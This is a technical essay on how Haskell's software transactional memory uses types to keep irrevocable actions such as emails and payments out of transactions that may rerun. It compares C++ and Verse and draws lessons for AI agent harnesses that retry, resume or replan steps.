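# Software transactional memory's ban on irrevocable actions as a precedent for retryable agents

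## Transactions, reruns and actions that cannot be undone

Software transactional memory (STM) coordinates a program's threads, or separate strands of execution, when they use the same memory at the same time. The programmer marks a group of operations as a transaction, and the system makes the group take effect as a whole or not at all. To do this, the system may run the group, discard the result and run it again. A transaction therefore must not contain an irrevocable action, one whose effects the system cannot undo, such as sending an email. The compiler for the programming language Haskell enforces this rule before a program runs by rejecting input and output inside a transaction.

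In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. Agents also abandon and repeat work, and their actions include payments and emails. How far Haskell's ban can guide agent design depends on which steps an agent repeats and what happens to the effects of the first attempt.

### A transfer between two accounts

The usual example of a transaction is a bank transfer. *Beautiful concurrency* (Peyton Jones, 2007) sets the task of moving money between two accounts in memory so that no other thread can see the money gone from one account but not yet in the other. The transfer reads and writes each account, and a program that stops halfway through loses the money.

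Two complete transfers can also go wrong if they overlap. *Observationally Cooperative Multithreading* (Stone, O'Neill and colleagues, 2015) describes two threads that withdraw $5 and $10 from the same account. The balance should fall by $15. But if the second thread runs from start to finish between the first thread's read and its write, the first thread writes a balance calculated from the old one, and the account ends up only $5 lower.

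A transaction prevents both accidents. If it commits, its effects become final and other threads see them all at once, and if it aborts, none survive. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) takes the idea from contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none.

Locks are the older way to get this result. A thread locks both accounts, does its work and unlocks them, while other threads wait. But two threads transferring money in opposite directions can each take one lock and wait forever for the other lock. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, write that most locking is also unnecessary. If two processes run at the same rate and each transaction touches one of *n* objects at random, they need a lock about once in *n* transactions. They proposed letting transactions run without locks and checking for conflicts at the end.

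### Optimistic execution

Their scheme has a read phase, a validation phase and a write phase. Peyton Jones describes a version for transactional memory, which works like this:

1. The system opens an empty log that belongs to one thread.
2. The thread runs the body of the transaction without taking locks. Every write goes into the log and leaves memory alone. Every read looks in the log first and then in memory, and the system notes the value it found there.
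3. When the body ends, the system validates the log by comparing each value that the thread read from memory with the value there now.
4. If all of them match, the transaction commits, and the system copies the logged writes into memory. Other threads perceive validation and commit as one indivisible step.
5. If any value differs, the transaction aborts. The system empties the log and runs the body again from the start.

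For example, accounts A, B and C hold $100, $50 and $20. Thread 1 moves $5 from A to B while thread 2 moves $10 from A to C.

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | A, B, C in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads A = 100, logs A = 95 | | 100, 50, 20 |
| 2 | | reads A = 100 and C = 20, logs A = 90 and C = 30 | 100, 50, 20 |
| 3 | | validates and commits | 90, 50, 30 |
| 4 | reads B = 50, logs B = 55 | | 90, 50, 30 |
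| 5 | validates, finds 90 in A where it had read 100, aborts | | 90, 50, 30 |
| 6 | reruns: reads A = 90 and B = 50, logs A = 85 and B = 55 | | 90, 50, 30 |
| 7 | validates and commits | | 85, 55, 30 |

The accounts hold $170 in total before and after. Without the check in step 5, thread 1 would have written 95 into A and 55 into B, and the total would have been $180.

The abort in step 5 wastes only some computation, because thread 1's writes had never left its log. Suppose thread 1 also emails the customer the new balance as soon as it computes it. The first run sends "$95" and the rerun sends "$85". The customer gets two emails, and the first is false, since the account went from $100 to $90 to $85 and never held $95. *Composable Memory Transactions* (Harris, Marlow and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the same two dangers with a transaction that launches missiles if one number exceeds another.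 A rerun could launch a second salvo, and the first run could launch by mistake if another thread changed both numbers between the transaction's two reads.

The basic scheme does not limit how many times a transaction reruns. Kung and Robinson expected repeated failures to be rare, and proposed shutting out all other transactions when one keeps failing.

### Which actions a system can take back

Gray sorts actions by what an abort requires. An unprotected action, such as a write to a scratch file, needs no undoing. A protected action, such as an ordinary database update, can and must be undone. A real action cannot be undone, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. He illustrates the difference with Theseus, who unrolled a string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let Theseus undo his entry, but not his killing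 of the Minotaur.

Gray's real actions are what the STM literature calls irrevocable actions. The same action can belong to different classes for different systems. A card charge is a protected update for the bank's database, because the bank can reverse the entry in its own ledger before the transaction commits. The charge is irrevocable for the software of the shop that requested it, which has no access to that ledger and can only ask for a refund afterwards.

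### Rerun, rollback, replay, compensation and idempotence

Writers on recovery use these five words loosely, and an agent's designer who confuses them can pay a bill twice.

A rerun executes the body of a transaction again from the start. It reads everything again, so it may take a different path from the first run. Rollback restores the state from before the aborted attempt but does not start another attempt. An STM normally rolls back and then reruns, while a banking program that finds too little money in the account may roll back without rerunning.

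Replay goes forward through a record and reuses the results in it. After a crash, a database can restore an old copy of its data and apply the logged changes to it, as Gray describes. An agent runtime can similarly replay a finished tool call by giving the model the recorded result instead of calling the outside service again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) mentions one such system, AgentRewind, which rewinds an agent's context and workspace but treats external calls as irreversible and takes their results from its log.

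Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Gray cites the bookkeeper's rule of never altering the books. Whoever finds an error adds a correcting entry and leaves the original in place. Li likewise counts duplicate charges even if they were later refunded, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

Idempotence, unlike the other four, is a property of an operation. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the balance to 95" is idempotent and "subtract 5" is not. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2024) explains that the HTTP standard classifies GET, PUT and DELETE requests as idempotent, but not POST requests.

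| | Changing a variable | Charging a card | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | safe, if the first write never left the log | charges again | sends again, perhaps with different text |
| Rollback | restores the old value | restores the program's own records; the charge stands | restores the program's own records; the email stays in the inbox |
| Replay | writes the recorded value | returns the recorded receipt without a new charge | returns the recorded confirmation without a new email |
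| Compensation | writes a correcting value; other threads may have read the wrong one | refunds the money; the statement shows both entries | sends a correction, which the recipient may read too late |
| Idempotence | depends on the operation: "set to 95", but not "subtract 5" | only if the service recognises a repeat, for example by an idempotency key | normally absent: each call sends a new message |

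Rollback is dangerous for actions such as charging a card or sending an email, because it erases the program's memory of having acted but leaves the outside effect in place. A rerun can then charge the card a second time, since nothing in the restored state shows the first charge. Replay avoids this if the record is complete. But if the program crashes after the charge and before logging it, the log doesn't show whether the charge went through.

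The five also depend on one another. A system may crash during a rollback and have to restart it, so Gray requires undo operations to be idempotent. Each undo operation first checks a version number and does nothing if its work is already complete.

### How agents repeat and abandon steps

An AI agent runs in a loop. A language model receives a task and a list of tools, and generates text. When the text contains a tool call, which is a request to an outside program or service, the harness (the program around the model) executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates more text, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

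The basic agent loop has no counterpart to the STM's log. A tool call takes effect when the service executes it, whether or not the rest of the plan succeeds. An agent can then repeat or abandon a step in several ways.

The smallest unit an agent can retry is a single call, which the harness or the model repeats after a timeout or server error. As Li notes, the action may already have taken effect, so the caller doesn't know the outcome. In the experiments of *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, especially at higher fault rates. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests coding agents, uses a more careful rule. Its harness allows three attempts in total, with waits of one and two seconds, but never automatically repeats an edit or anything else that might have a side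 effect. In those cases it only checks that the environment responds, using a harmless command such as `pwd`, which prints the current directory.

Retrying helps when a first mistake does no damage. In one test in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), an agent had to pick a suitable tool among distractors. Two retries, with feedback on its errors, raised an upper bound on its success rate from 0.50 to 0.70. For destructive or irreversible tasks, the paper treats the first failure as final because a later attempt cannot undo harm such as a leaked password.

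Resuming from a checkpoint can repeat more actions. The runtime saves the agent's state from time to time and, after a crash, continues from the last save, so the agent may repeat anything it did between that save and the crash. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) study this on LangGraph and Temporal, two systems for running long workflows, and point out that the agent's authority to act may also have changed in the meantime.

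Resuming an agent also differs from rerunning an ordinary program, because a language model writes its request anew, while an STM reruns the same code. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second request often differs subtly from the first, so the server treats it as new and pays twice. The paper proposes recording irreversible effects and, when the agent restores a checkpoint, making it either replay the recorded effect or explicitly start a separate line of work.

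A runtime can also use the same checkpoints to compare two approaches, by starting a branch for each from one saved state and keeping the better result. Discarding the other branch deletes its state inside the runtime but does not cancel a hotel room that the branch booked. No step has run twice, so a defence that only looks for duplicates would miss the problem.

Replanning can leave similar unwanted effects. Suppose an agent books a flight, fails to find a hotel and decides to take a train to another city instead. The flight ticket was correct when the agent bought it, but it has no use in the new plan. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Benchmarks exist for replanning and other recovery from tool failures, but according to Li they measure task completion and do not track whether a failed write took effect.

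The crudest policy is to restart the whole run. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on personal computers, reruns the system from the same query when a run times out, loses access to a resource because a tool failed, or ends without a readable answer. This is reasonable for a benchmark that needs only one answer to grade, but rerunning a plan that sends emails could send them twice.

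### One email and twenty steps

Suppose a plan begins by sending an email and then takes twenty further steps. Each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any failure restarts the plan from the beginning. The chance that an attempt gets through all twenty steps is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67.

The plan takes an average of 1/0.67, or about 1.5, attempts to succeed. Every attempt starts by sending the email, so the plan sends about 1.5 emails on average. About 67% of plans send exactly one email, 22% send two, and 11% send three or more.

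If the email comes last instead, a failed attempt never reaches it, and the plan sends only one email. The plan still needs 1.5 attempts on average, so the new order saves no work.

The average number of emails sent depends on how many steps follow the email. If *m* steps follow, each attempt that sends the email has a 0.98^*m* chance of finishing, so the average is 1/0.98^*m*. That is about 1.2 with ten later steps and about 7.5 with a hundred.

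The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. In Gray's hardware example, two mirrored discs that fail independently will both be down about once in 3,000 years, but a more realistic analysis gives once in 800 years. For an agent, the worst dependence is a fault that persists across attempts. If the password for step twelve has expired, every attempt that reaches that step fails there. A harness that gives up after five attempts will have sent five emails and completed nothing, whereas it would have sent none if the email were the last step. If failures instead bunch together in a few bad attempts, more than 67% of attempts finish and the average falls below 1.5.

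The calculation also assumes that sending always works and that the harness receives confirmation. Even if the email is the last step, the mail server's reply can get lost. The harness then treats the send as failed and restarts the plan, and the customer may get a second email.

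## How Haskell's types keep input and output out of transactions

In the plan that opens with an email, nothing marks the email as a step that must not happen twice, so whoever orders the steps has to remember this. Haskell gives every expression a type, and the compiler checks that the types fit together before the program can run. Harris and colleagues used these types to keep irrevocable actions out of transactions, and GHC, the main Haskell compiler, has included their design since 2005.

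### Two dangers in one line of code

In code, the missile example that they wanted to rule out looks like this:

```
atomic { if (n>k) then launch_missiles(); S2 }
```

`S2` stands for whatever the transaction does next. The line can cause a repeat launch or a false launch, and fixing one may not fix the other.

The missiles can launch twice even when the decision to launch is correct. If *n* is 5 and *k* is 3, the program should launch them, but a conflict over some third variable in `S2` can still force the transaction to rerun and launch them again.

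A false launch happens on the first attempt. Suppose that every thread in the program takes care to keep *n* below *k*, and that another thread changes both numbers at an unlucky moment:

| Step | Launching thread | Other thread | *n*, *k* in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads *n* = 8 | | 8, 10 |
| 2 | | commits *n* = 1 and *k* = 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | reads *k* = 3, finds 8 > 3, launches | | 1, 3 |
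| 4 | validates, finds 1 in *n* where it had read 8, aborts | | 1, 3 |

The rerun reads 1 and 3 and launches nothing. At no time did *n* exceed *k* in memory, but the missiles are gone.

The missiles flew only once, so a launcher that ignores duplicate orders would not have helped. Validating the log just before the launch would have helped, but it would not prevent a repeat launch, because another thread can still interfere between the launch and the commit. To prevent both errors, the transaction must be certain to commit before anything is launched. Harris and colleagues achieved this by allowing only memory operations and pure calculation inside a transaction.

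### Actions as values

A type tells the compiler what kind of thing an expression is. Haskell programmers write it after a double colon, which they read as "has type". The online edition of Peyton Jones's tutorial at the School of Haskell compares two functions:

```haskell
f :: Int -> Int
g :: Int -> IO Int
```

The function `f` takes a whole number and returns a whole number. It is pure, so `f 42` gives the same answer every time and has no side effects. `g` also takes a whole number, but it returns an action. When the program performs that action, it may read the keyboard or change a variable before it yields a number, which may differ each time.

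A value of type `IO a` is an action that may do input or output and then yields a value of type `a`, where `a` stands for any type. Reading a character from the keyboard has the type `IO Char`. Printing one has the type `IO ()`, where `()` is a type with a single value, used when an action has no useful result to return.

Creating an action does not perform it. The expression `putChar 'x'` prints nothing by itself, just as a signed cheque moves no money until somebody cashes it. A program can store the action, pass it to a function or throw it away. Haskell performs only the action called `main`, together with whatever other actions the programmer has built into it. The usual way to build a larger action from smaller ones is a `do` block, which lists them in order:

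```haskell
main :: IO ()
main = do
  c <- getChar
  putChar c
  putChar c
```

This program reads a character, names it `c` and prints it twice.

Transactions use a second type of action, `STM a`. It also yields a value of type `a`, and `do` blocks combine it in the same way, but it can do far less. Its main operations work on a `TVar a`, a transactional variable that holds a value of type `a`:

| Operation | Type | What it does |
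|---|---|---|
| `readTVar` | `TVar a -> STM a` | reads a transactional variable |
| `writeTVar` | `TVar a -> a -> STM ()` | gives a transactional variable a new value |
| `retry` | `STM a` | abandons the current attempt and waits before trying again |
| `orElse` | `STM a -> STM a -> STM a` | combines two actions so that the second runs if the first calls `retry` |
| `atomically` | `STM a -> IO a` | turns an `STM` action into an `IO` action that runs it as one transaction |

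The 2005 paper uses the shorter name `atomic` for `atomically`.

A withdrawal from a bank account then takes four lines:

```haskell
withdraw :: TVar Int -> Int -> STM ()
withdraw acc amount = do
  bal <- readTVar acc
  writeTVar acc (bal - amount)
```

Haskell also has ordinary mutable variables, called `IORef`s. Reading or writing one is an `IO` action, so a transaction can't do it. The system would not log such a write, so it could not discard it after an abort. Pure calculation uses a great deal of memory internally, but it needs no log entries because its result does not depend on when or how often it runs. The STM therefore tracks only the operations on `TVar`s, which are comparatively rare in a Haskell program.

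### Why the missile transaction does not compile

In real Haskell, with the two numbers in the transactional variables `xv` and `yv`, the dangerous transaction reads:

```haskell
atomically (do
  x <- readTVar xv
  y <- readTVar yv
  if x > y then launchMissiles else return ())
```

Here `launchMissiles` has the type `IO ()`. The compiler's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. `atomically` accepts only an argument of type `STM a`, so the `do` block must be an `STM` action.
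2. All the lines of a `do` block must be actions of the same kind, so each line must be an `STM` action.
3. `readTVar xv` and `readTVar yv` have the type `STM Int` and pass.
4. Both branches of the `if` must have the type `STM ()`. The expression `return ()`, which does nothing, exists for `STM` as well as for `IO` and passes.
5. `launchMissiles` has the type `IO ()`. This doesn't match, so the compiler reports an error and produces no program.

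The compiler rejects `launchMissiles` inside a transaction because of its `IO` type, even in the School of Haskell's version, where it only prints "Zzzing!". A programmer can't hide the launch in a helper function, because a helper that performs `launchMissiles` also has an `IO` type, as does any function that performs the helper. A pure function could return the launch as a value but could not perform it.

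In a revised version of their paper from 2008, Harris and colleagues explain that the ban holds because the interface has no function of type `IO a -> STM a`. Such a function would defeat the ban, since it could relabel the launch as an `STM` action. The function `atomically` converts only in the other direction, from `STM` to `IO`.

That direction is safe because a transaction as a whole behaves like any other `IO` action. Its parts are tentative, but once it has committed, other threads can see its effects and act on them, and the STM will not undo them. The opposite direction would put an `IO` action, which the STM cannot undo, inside a transaction that might have to be rolled back. For the same reason, a transaction cannot contain another call to `atomically`, which would be an `IO` action inside an `STM` action. Programmers keep small steps such as `withdraw` as `STM` actions, combine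 them, and apply `atomically` once to the combination.

The types also keep ordinary code from using transactional variables directly. If an `IO` block prints "Withdrawing..." and then calls `withdraw` directly, the compiler rejects it. The block must call `atomically (withdraw acc 10)` instead. Without this rule, a thread could change an account outside a transaction, and transactions would lose their isolation.

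The 2005 paper backs the informal account with a formal model of a small language, in which a program runs as a sequence of steps. An `IO` step can carry a label for a character read or printed, but an `STM` step cannot. The rule for a successful transaction combines any number of `STM` steps into a single unlabelled `IO` step. A transaction in this model therefore cannot print a character.

The technique also works for other kinds of transaction. In *Software Transactional Memory with Interactions*, Miculan and Peressotti (2020) designed transactions that can exchange data before they commit. When two transactions touch the same variable, the system merges them, and if any participating thread aborts, all of them do. If transactions could send email, a failure in one thread could make an email sent by another false. Miculan and Peressotti write that the design would work in any language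 that can forbid irreversible effects, and they chose Haskell because its types make this easy. They replaced `STM` with two new action types, one for isolated transactions and one for those that can merge, and neither allows `IO`.

### Why `retry` and `orElse` depend on the ban

So far, transactions have rerun because threads got in each other's way. `retry` makes abandoning an attempt a normal way to wait. Harris and colleagues introduce it with a function, `getR`, that takes a number of units from a shared stock. With longer variable names than theirs, it reads:

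```haskell
getR :: TVar Int -> Int -> STM ()
getR stock wanted = do
  available <- readTVar stock
  if available >= wanted
    then writeTVar stock (available - wanted)
    else retry
```

If the stock is too low, `retry` discards the attempt. The system uses the log to identify the variables that the attempt read, and puts the thread to sleep until another thread changes one of them. Restarting sooner would be pointless because the thread would find the same stock.

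A larger transaction can call `getR` twice:

```haskell
atomically (do
  getR r1 3
  getR r2 7)
```

Suppose `r1` holds 5 units and `r2` holds 4. The first call takes 3 units from `r1` and logs 2 as its new value. The second call needs 7 units from `r2`, finds only 4, and calls `retry`. The system throws away the log, so `r1` still holds 5 and other threads never see the value 2.

If `getR` could also print "3 units taken", the message would be false, and it might appear again each time the thread woke up. Whoever wrote `getR` could not prevent this, because the `retry` comes from a later step that somebody else may have added. The ban lets programmers combine such functions without reading their code.

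`orElse` relies on it even more directly. Suppose the program can fall back on a third stock, `r3`, which holds 20 units:

```haskell
atomically ((do getR r1 3
                getR r2 7)
            `orElse`
            getR r3 10)
```

The system gives the first alternative its own log, nested inside the transaction's main log. When the alternative calls `retry`, the system discards its writes and starts the second alternative with `r1` unchanged by the first. The transaction commits with 5, 4 and 10 units in the three stocks.

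An abandoned alternative leaves no writes, but the enclosing transaction must still keep a record of the alternative's reads and validate them together with its own. The transaction took 10 units from `r3` only because `r2` held too little. If another thread refills `r2` before the commit, the transaction should run again. Harris and colleagues admit in the 2008 version that they had missed this requirement at first.

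With `orElse`, the paper also turns the waiting function into one that reports failure:

```haskell
nonBlockGetR :: TVar Int -> Int -> STM Bool
nonBlockGetR stock wanted =
  (do getR stock wanted
      return True)
  `orElse` return False
```

A result of `False` means that nothing has happened, so the caller can safely try something else. A caller who gets an error from a payment service cannot draw the same conclusion.

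The paper extends the idea with a function `merge`, which takes a list of `STM` actions and performs the first one that can finish. Its one-line definition puts `orElse` between the items of the list. The paper states that a corresponding function for `IO` actions is impossible to write in Concurrent Haskell, the version of the language with threads. Trying the actions in turn would not work, because an `IO` action might print half its output before getting stuck.

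Exceptions raised a similar problem. Suppose a transaction takes an item from a queue, then hits an error that a handler inside the same transaction catches. In the 2005 design, the item stayed out of the queue, and the programmer needed a special function to put it back. The 2008 version discards the failed part's writes before the handler runs, so the programmer doesn't have to write code to undo them.

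### What the compiler guarantees

The guarantee applies to programs that avoid a few library functions with "unsafe" in their names. In such a program, a transaction can calculate, use transactional variables, call `retry` and `orElse`, and raise or catch exceptions. Other threads and people outside the program can observe nothing of a discarded attempt except the time it took.

When an exception escapes from a transaction, the transaction aborts and its writes are discarded, but the exception can carry out a value that the transaction read. Harris and colleagues allow this deliberately, arguing that a programmer can hardly fix an error without any clue to its cause. The system validates the transaction's log before it lets the exception out. If the reads were inconsistent, it discards the exception and reruns the transaction, because those reads may have caused the error.

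The ban covers more than dangerous actions. Launching a missile, reading a clock and reading a file all have type `IO`, so a transaction can do none of them. The wider ban is partly useful, because clocks and files lie outside the STM's log and the system could not check at commit whether a value read from one still holds. But a slightly old time of day would be good enough for many programs, and the compiler still rejects a clock read inside their transactions.

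A programmer can read the clock first and pass the time into the transaction as an ordinary value. Every rerun then uses the same time, which may be badly out of date if the transaction has slept for an hour in `retry`. Haskell's basic library, documented in *base-4.22.0.0*, offers another way for timers. The function `registerDelay` is an `IO` action that returns a transactional variable, and the runtime changes this variable from `False` to `True` after a set number of microseconds. A transaction can then wait up to about five seconds for 3 units:

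```haskell
do timer <- registerDelay 5000000
   atomically ((do getR r 3
                   return True)
               `orElse`
               (do expired <- readTVar timer
                   if expired then return False else retry))
```

The passage of time reaches the transaction as a change in memory, which the log can track like any other.

The compiler does not check whether the committed result is right. Peyton Jones concedes in his closing remarks at the School of Haskell that with STM "you can still write buggy programs". The function `withdraw` above will take $10 from an account that holds $5 and commit a balance of −$5. Two threads can also wait forever, each for a change that only the other would make. An older version of the library, described in Hackage's *Control.Monad.STM*, let programmers register a condition such as "no balance is negative". The system tested the condition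 at the end of every later transaction and aborted any that broke it. These checks happened only at run time and caught only violations of the conditions programmers had written. GHC's current STM module no longer lists the functions for registering them.

The ban does not limit `IO` actions outside transactions. Peyton Jones's tutorial defines a function, `nTimes`, that performs any `IO` action as often as the caller likes. The tutorial uses it to print "Hello" ten times, and it could send an email ten times in the same way. The types prevent the STM from repeating an `IO` action when it reruns a transaction, but they don't prevent a programmer from putting a payment in a loop.

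### Getting around the ban

GHC does provide the missing function of type `IO a -> STM a`, under the name `unsafeIOToSTM`. Its documentation calls using it "a highly dangerous thing to do" and gives three reasons. The system often runs a transaction several times, so any side effects may be repeated. The transaction may have seen an inconsistent view of memory when the `IO` action runs. The system may also abort the transaction in the middle of the action, skipping the exception handlers that would normally clean up. An action that has taken a lock or is using a file may therefore never release it, and the documentation predicts random deadlocks.

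The first two warnings are the repeat launch and the false launch again. The danger of stopping halfway comes from how GHC handles infinite loops, which Clover and Marlow (2008) discuss in *Where STM is unstable at the moment, and how we can fix it*. Suppose a transaction would loop forever if two variables were equal, but the rest of the program never lets them be equal. An inconsistent read can still make them look equal. The transaction then never reaches the validation at its end, so GHC has to check running transactions periodically and stop any that have gone wrong. Clover reports a test program that deadlocked just from printing text through `unsafeIOToSTM`.

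The ban exists only in the types. In GHC's source code, `IO` and `STM` actions have the same internal representation, and `unsafeIOToSTM` only changes the type. The library itself uses the function in one place, to attach debugging information to an exception. According to a comment there, this is safe because the attached code will never start a transaction. A person had to check this because the compiler cannot.

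### Returning the action

Since an action is a value, a transaction can choose one without performing it. The missile program needs only small changes:

```haskell
join (atomically (do
  x <- readTVar xv
  y <- readTVar yv
  if x > y then return launchMissiles
           else return (return ())))
```

`return launchMissiles` is an `STM` action whose result is the launch action, so the `do` block now has the type `STM (IO ())` and the compiler accepts it. `atomically` runs the transaction and returns the selected action after the commit, and `join` then performs it. An aborted attempt may also have selected the launch, but the runtime discards that result with the rest of the attempt.

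The same method repairs the bank transfer that sent one customer two emails:

```haskell
pay :: TVar Int -> TVar Int -> Int -> IO ()
pay from to amount = join (atomically (do
  a <- readTVar from
  writeTVar from (a - amount)
  b <- readTVar to
  writeTVar to (b + amount)
  return (sendEmail ("Your balance is $" ++ show (a - amount)))))
```

The first attempt still prepares an email with the figure $95, but that email is discarded when validation fails. The rerun reads $90 and commits, and the customer receives only the rerun's email, with the correct figure of $85.

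This is the simplest form of deferral, and it needs no support from the STM. In 2010 John Launchbury proposed giving it names in the library, `atomicallyIO` for the combination of `join` and `atomically` and `afterCommit` for the final `return`. Marlow (2010), in *Proposed addition to stm*, passed the proposal on and called the idiom useful, but was reluctant to add a function that merely renamed `return`. In the same discussion, van Laarhoven (2010) pointed out a trap in the new name:

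```haskell
atomicallyIO (do
  afterCommit (print 1)
  afterCommit (print 2))
```

This prints only 2 because a `do` block yields the result of its last line and discards the first line's action without an error message. A programmer who joins two transactions that each return an email must therefore write extra code to combine the emails. `orElse` doesn't have this problem because an alternative that calls `retry` never returns an action.

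With this idiom, there is no longer a guarantee that either everything takes effect or nothing does. If the program crashes after the commit but before `join` performs the action, the email is never sent, and nothing on disk shows that it should have been, because the action existed only in memory. The new balances in memory are also lost, because an STM does not protect its data against crashes. The damage is worse if another thread has already saved the new balances to disk, because after a restart the program has a record of the payment but none of the email.

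This can happen without a crash. One Haskell thread can interrupt another at almost any moment, for example to enforce a time limit, and the interruption may fall just after the commit. The mailing-list post *joinAtomicallyWithMask, and a potential resource leak in http-client* proposes blocking such interruptions from the commit until the returned action takes over. This would protect against interruptions but not against a power cut.

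An action that fails after the commit cannot undo the commit either. If the mail server rejects the email, the money has still moved. *STM Finalizers*, another proposal from the Haskell mailing lists, would let the transaction commit only if the action succeeds.

The state that justified the action may also change before the action runs. Another thread can lower *x* between the commit and the launch. Two threads can send their emails in the opposite order from their commits, so the customer might read "$85" first and "$90" second, although the account now holds $85.

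Lastly, a transaction cannot use the result of an action that runs after it. A shop that charges a card wants to record whether the charge went through, and so it needs a second transaction:

```haskell
do atomically (writeTVar order Charging)
   receipt <- chargeCard 20
   atomically (writeTVar order (Paid receipt))
```

Rerunning either transaction is safe and doesn't repeat the charge. But other threads can see the order marked `Charging` between the two transactions. If the thread making the charge dies then, the order stays marked `Charging`, and that mark doesn't show whether the customer has paid.

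## Bans in other languages and in databases

Haskell's designers could keep input and output out of transactions with little extra machinery, because the language already gave those actions their own type. In most languages, the type of a function that sends an email doesn't show that it sends anything. A designer who wants the same ban there has to mark the dangerous operations, or the safe ones, in some other way. The designer also needs a rule for unmarked functions, and that rule largely determines which irrevocable actions can still run inside a transaction.

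### C++ and the `transaction_safe` mark

The C++ committee first chose to check at compile time. It set out its design in ISO's *Technical Specification for C++ Extensions for Transactional Memory* (2014), a draft whose final version followed in 2015. The design adds atomic blocks, which contain transactions, and the keyword `transaction_safe`, which marks a function that a transaction may call. A withdrawal that emails the customer would look like this:

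```cpp
void send_email(int balance);      // defined in another file

void withdraw(int& balance, int amount) {
  atomic_noexcept {
    balance -= amount;
    send_email(balance);           // error: not transaction-safe
  }
}
```

The compiler rejects the call because `send_email` is not declared `transaction_safe`. Adding the declaration would only move the error to the line in the other file that contacts the mail server, because a `transaction_safe` function must have a safe body.

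Programmers don't have to mark every safe function. If the compiler has already read the body of an ordinary function, it determines whether the function is safe by checking its statements and calls. Functions whose bodies are in other files need the mark, and the compiler treats them as unsafe without it. A forgotten mark therefore causes a compile error rather than allowing an irrevocable action inside a transaction.

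The main gap concerns virtual functions, which a class defines and its subclasses may replace. The compiler often cannot tell which version a call will run. A strict rule could require every replacement to be safe too, but this was awkward for the standard exception classes, whose virtual function `what` returns an error message. Many programmers have written their own versions of `what`. Maurer, Boehm and colleagues, who drafted the wording, noted that a strict rule would have "serious ripple effects" on code whose writers had never heard of transactions. They added a weaker mark that subclasses may ignore. The reference page *Transactional memory (TM TS)* lists it under its final name, `transaction_safe_dynamic`.

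The draft specification gives an example of what can then go wrong. A subclass prints a line of text whenever the program deletes one of its objects, and an atomic block deletes such an object through a pointer to the parent class. The compiler accepts this, but the program has undefined behaviour, which means the C++ rules don't restrict what it will do. It might print the line twice, crash, or appear to work.

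*Sandboxing for Software Transactional Memory with Deferred Updates* (Machens 2014) describes another way past the check. An inconsistent read can cause an infinite loop in Haskell. In C++, the value read may also be the address of a function, in which case the transaction may jump to a wrong address and run code that the compiler would never have allowed there. An STM for C++ can validate the transaction before each risky jump, though this slows it down. Machens also mentions that programmers can deliberately exempt code from the STM's control, for example with GCC's "pure" functions, much as Haskell programmers can with `unsafeIOToSTM`.

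### Why C++ gave up the compile-time check

The 2015 design had few users. Zardoshti, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Transactional Memory Support in C++*, partly blame the ban. To call a function from an atomic block, a programmer may have to change the type of every function that it calls in turn. This is laborious in a program with many source files, and impossible if some of those functions are in a library whose source code the programmer doesn't have.

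The ban also made debugging harder. Programmers could not print a value from inside a transaction or use assertions, because an assertion prints a message when it fails. An error message on a path that almost never ran made a whole function unusable inside a transaction. One function in the draft specification prints only if its argument is negative and the program is in verbose mode, and an atomic block still cannot call it.

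The design also faced obstacles other than the ban. Zardoshti and colleagues put the slowdown from tracking memory accesses in software at 50% or more for common benchmarks running on one thread. GCC was the only major compiler to support the design, and other compiler makers were waiting for evidence that anyone wanted it. The paper also cites earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, who considered the compile-time guarantee the main benefit of transaction-safe functions. The history of C++ therefore shows how hard a ban is to adopt when it arrives after the libraries, not that programmers will reject a ban as such. Haskell's `IO` type spreads in the same way, but Haskell's libraries already used it when STM was introduced.

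The committee's study group then proposed a smaller design with one kind of atomic block, written `atomic do`. *Transactional Memory Lite Support in C++* (Spear, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) explains why the design doesn't require compilers to reject dangerous code. A programmer may know that the dangerous line never runs inside a transaction. The group also wanted to let compilers support more operations, and to avoid a "viral" safety mark that spreads from function to function.

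The current version, ISO's *Extensions to C++ for Transactional Memory Version 2* (2026), is a white paper and not yet part of any C++ standard. It lists the library functions that an atomic block may not use, including those for input and output, clocks and the random device. Input or output inside an atomic block is undefined behaviour, and the compiler need not report it. Each compiler may choose its own rule for a call to an ordinary function in another file, such as `send_email` above.

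Whether a transaction can send an email therefore depends on the compiler. Spear and colleagues allow for a strict compiler that refuses to build the program. Their prototype instead makes all other transactions wait before it runs a forbidden instruction, so the email is sent once. The 2015 design had a separate kind of block, `synchronized`, for code that needs this treatment. A programmer who tests with a compiler like the prototype may rely on behaviour that the white paper does not promise. GCC (2026) still documents `__transaction_atomic`, which follows a draft earlier than the 2015 specification.

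### Effects in Verse

Verse, the language that Epic Games introduced in 2023 for building games inside Fortnite, had no old libraries to convert. Its functions declare their effects in angle brackets. `<transacts>` means that the function's actions can be rolled back, and a function needs this effect to change a variable. `<no_rollback>` means that they can't be. Functions are `<no_rollback>` by default, so Verse, like the 2015 C++ design, forbids unmarked functions in code that may be rolled back.

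Verse's compiler rejects calls to `no_rollback` functions anywhere in a failure context, such as the condition of an `if`. Verse runs the condition and keeps its changes only if every part succeeds. For example, a condition might take ten coins from a player and then look for a free slot in the player's inventory. If there is no free slot, Verse restores the coins and continues with the `else` branch. If the condition could also call a `no_rollback` function that announces the purchase to the other players, Verse couldn't undo the announcement when the purchase failed.

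The failure here comes from the program's logic rather than a conflict with another thread, and Verse does not rerun the condition. The nearest equivalent in Haskell is an `orElse` whose first alternative calls `retry`. A false announcement can happen even without a rerun, so a ban can be useful in systems that only abandon work.

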